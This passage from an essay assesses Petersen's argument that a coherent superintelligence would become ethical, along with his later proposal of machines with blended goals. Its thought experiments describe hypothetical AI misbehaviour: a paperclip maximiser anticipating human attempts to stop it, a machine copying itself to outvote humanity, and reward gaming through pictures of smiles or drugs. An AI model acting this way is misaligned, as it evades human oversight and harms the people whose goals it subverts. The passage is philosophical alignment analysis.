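A paperclip maximiser values itself only as a way of making paperclips, and would melt itself down if that produced more of them, so it isn't an egoist. It could accept everything Parfit believed about personal identity and treat itself and us with the same indifference.

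Teleological threads don't group us with the machine either, because Bostrom sorts agents into threads by their values. Someone who wants to live and a machine that wants to use her for raw material have very different values, so they seem to belong to different threads. Petersen answers that there may be no fact about who shares a thread while the machine is still working out its goal. That would make some cases unclear, but not all of them, just as some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

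### Other people's goals as facts

Petersen's seventh step requires the machine to take everyone's goals into account. The machine could do this by using its knowledge of those goals for its own purposes, or by wanting the goals to be met. An angler does the first when he considers what a trout wants in order to choose a fly. Someone who keeps a pet trout and wants it to be happy does the second.

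A coherent agent has to use all its relevant knowledge. A paperclip maximiser would therefore study people's goals closely, because people might try to stop it. Knowing that eight billion people want to live would not conflict with its goal unless it also wanted people to get what they want.

The constraint example shows the same problem. E is a fact about the designers, but the weight between E and U determines how much that fact affects the machine's goal. If the weight is zero, accepting only T scores 5, accepting only U scores 3 and accepting both scores 2, so the machine makes tiny clips even though it has correctly understood its designers.

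Dung's point that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation also applies to Petersen's argument, though Dung wasn't replying to it. The motivation could come from a value criterion that mentions people's wishes, or from training, but Petersen hasn't shown that it comes from coherence.

### Whether a coherent compromise would be ethical

If a machine adopted everyone's goals as its own, many of those goals would conflict. Petersen expects the machine to reconcile them as it reconciles conflicts within its own goal. He thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning. On his reading, both utilitarians and Kantians ask us to reason impartially about our own goals and other people's.

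But a coherent compromise can be unjust. Suppose ten people share a house, and nine of them want the tenth to do all the cleaning, while she wants everyone to share it. If the machine gives each person's wish equal weight and satisfies as many as it can, she does all the cleaning. We could give her wish extra weight because she would suffer more, or rule out the plan because it treats her as a servant, but these are moral judgements that coherence doesn't require.

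Some goals may deserve no weight at all. An impartial machine that counted every goal would include Caligula's wish to cause suffering, and might let him hurt a few people. We would probably want it to reject his goal completely, but then it would need a reason to treat his goal differently from the others.

Copying creates another problem. If each agent's goal counts equally, a machine could make ten billion copies of itself, outvote the world's roughly eight billion people, and go back to making paperclips. To prevent this, we would have to count all the copies as one agent or give them no vote. Counting them as one requires a way to tell which agents are the same, and Petersen has argued that there is no sharp line between one agent and another.

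There may be no single best compromise. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses theorems that create difficulties for any attempt to combine several aims that can't be reduced to one another. A machine could still choose a compromise, but others might be just as coherent.

Petersen compares his proposal to *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky introduced in 2004. Roughly, the idea is that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. Someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water would not want it if she knew what it was, so the superintelligence wouldn't give it to her.

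This deals with mistaken wishes better than a compromise among the goals people already have. It might also help the tenth housemate, if the others would be ashamed after thinking about it. But it wouldn't help her if they still wanted a servant after full reflection, unless the machine left the matter alone because the ten disagreed. Yudkowsky meant his proposal as a goal for designers to give a machine, whereas Petersen hopes that a machine that starts with the goal of making paperclips could reach something similar.

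### Petersen's estimate

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. This is his personal judgement, and he writes that he would have given better odds before he read Bostrom's book. He finds each step of the argument plausible but recognises that the steps are less likely to all be true. For example, if five independent steps each had a 79% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be about 31%.

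Petersen estimates a 30% chance that a superintelligence would be ethical by nature. Even that chance would matter if his estimate is right, because some philanthropists have moved money from fighting hunger to AI safety, and he thinks a risk much lower than Bostrom's estimate should affect how they divide it. But he also agrees with Bostrom that we should be very careful, since there would still be a 70% chance that a superintelligence would not be ethical by nature.

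The figure seems too high if it depends on this argument alone. If four steps each had a 90% chance of being right, but the step from the machine's own goals to its designers' goals had only a 20% chance, the whole argument would have about a 13% chance of being right. A superintelligence might still be ethical for some other reason, such as careful design.

### Petersen's later proposal

By 2020 Petersen was calling the comfort offered by his earlier argument "pretty cold". *Machines learning values* accepts that a superintelligence could pursue a goal completely foreign to us, and asks how to design one that wouldn't. He still suspects that any intelligent agent must seek coherence. But he no longer relies on coherence to produce decent goals, and writes that we don't want a superintelligence to learn just any complicated goal.

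Petersen proposes giving a machine several simple goals that blend into a complicated one. He calls such a machine *miktotelic*, from the Greek for "blended goal". Suppose we want it to make people happy. If we reward it only for seeing smiles, it might cover the planet in tiny pictures of smiling faces. But we could also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness, certain brain scans and an absence of coercion. It would have to balance these signals, and it might eventually work out that happiness causes most of them.

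Petersen uses the example of a frog that snaps at a small dark spot to explain why several signals might work better than one. We can't tell whether the frog is after flies or just dark spots, and it will swallow a metal ball that flies past. If it also needs the spot to be warm, to buzz and to smell right, it makes more sense to think that it is after flies. Similarly, a machine that needs many signs of happiness is harder to satisfy with a fake, though a drug might still do it by making people smile, laugh and report that they were happy.

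The designers would also have to decide how much each signal mattered. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. With some invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
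| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard scores higher with the first set of weights and Columbia with the second. Raiffa and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives. They then committed to the decision in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept.

Petersen suggests starting the machine with basic reactions that match our moral judgements, such as an aversion to violence. It would look for principles that explain these reactions, and revise the principles or the reactions when they conflict. It might conclude, for example, that violence is sometimes justified in defence of others. Philosophers call this method *reflective equilibrium*, and Petersen thinks a superintelligence could become better at it than we are.

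The machine would need the right starting reactions in the right proportions. Petersen calls this the *recipe problem*. Cooks can work out a complicated recipe by trial and error, but he expects that we would probably not get another try after our first error with a superintelligence.
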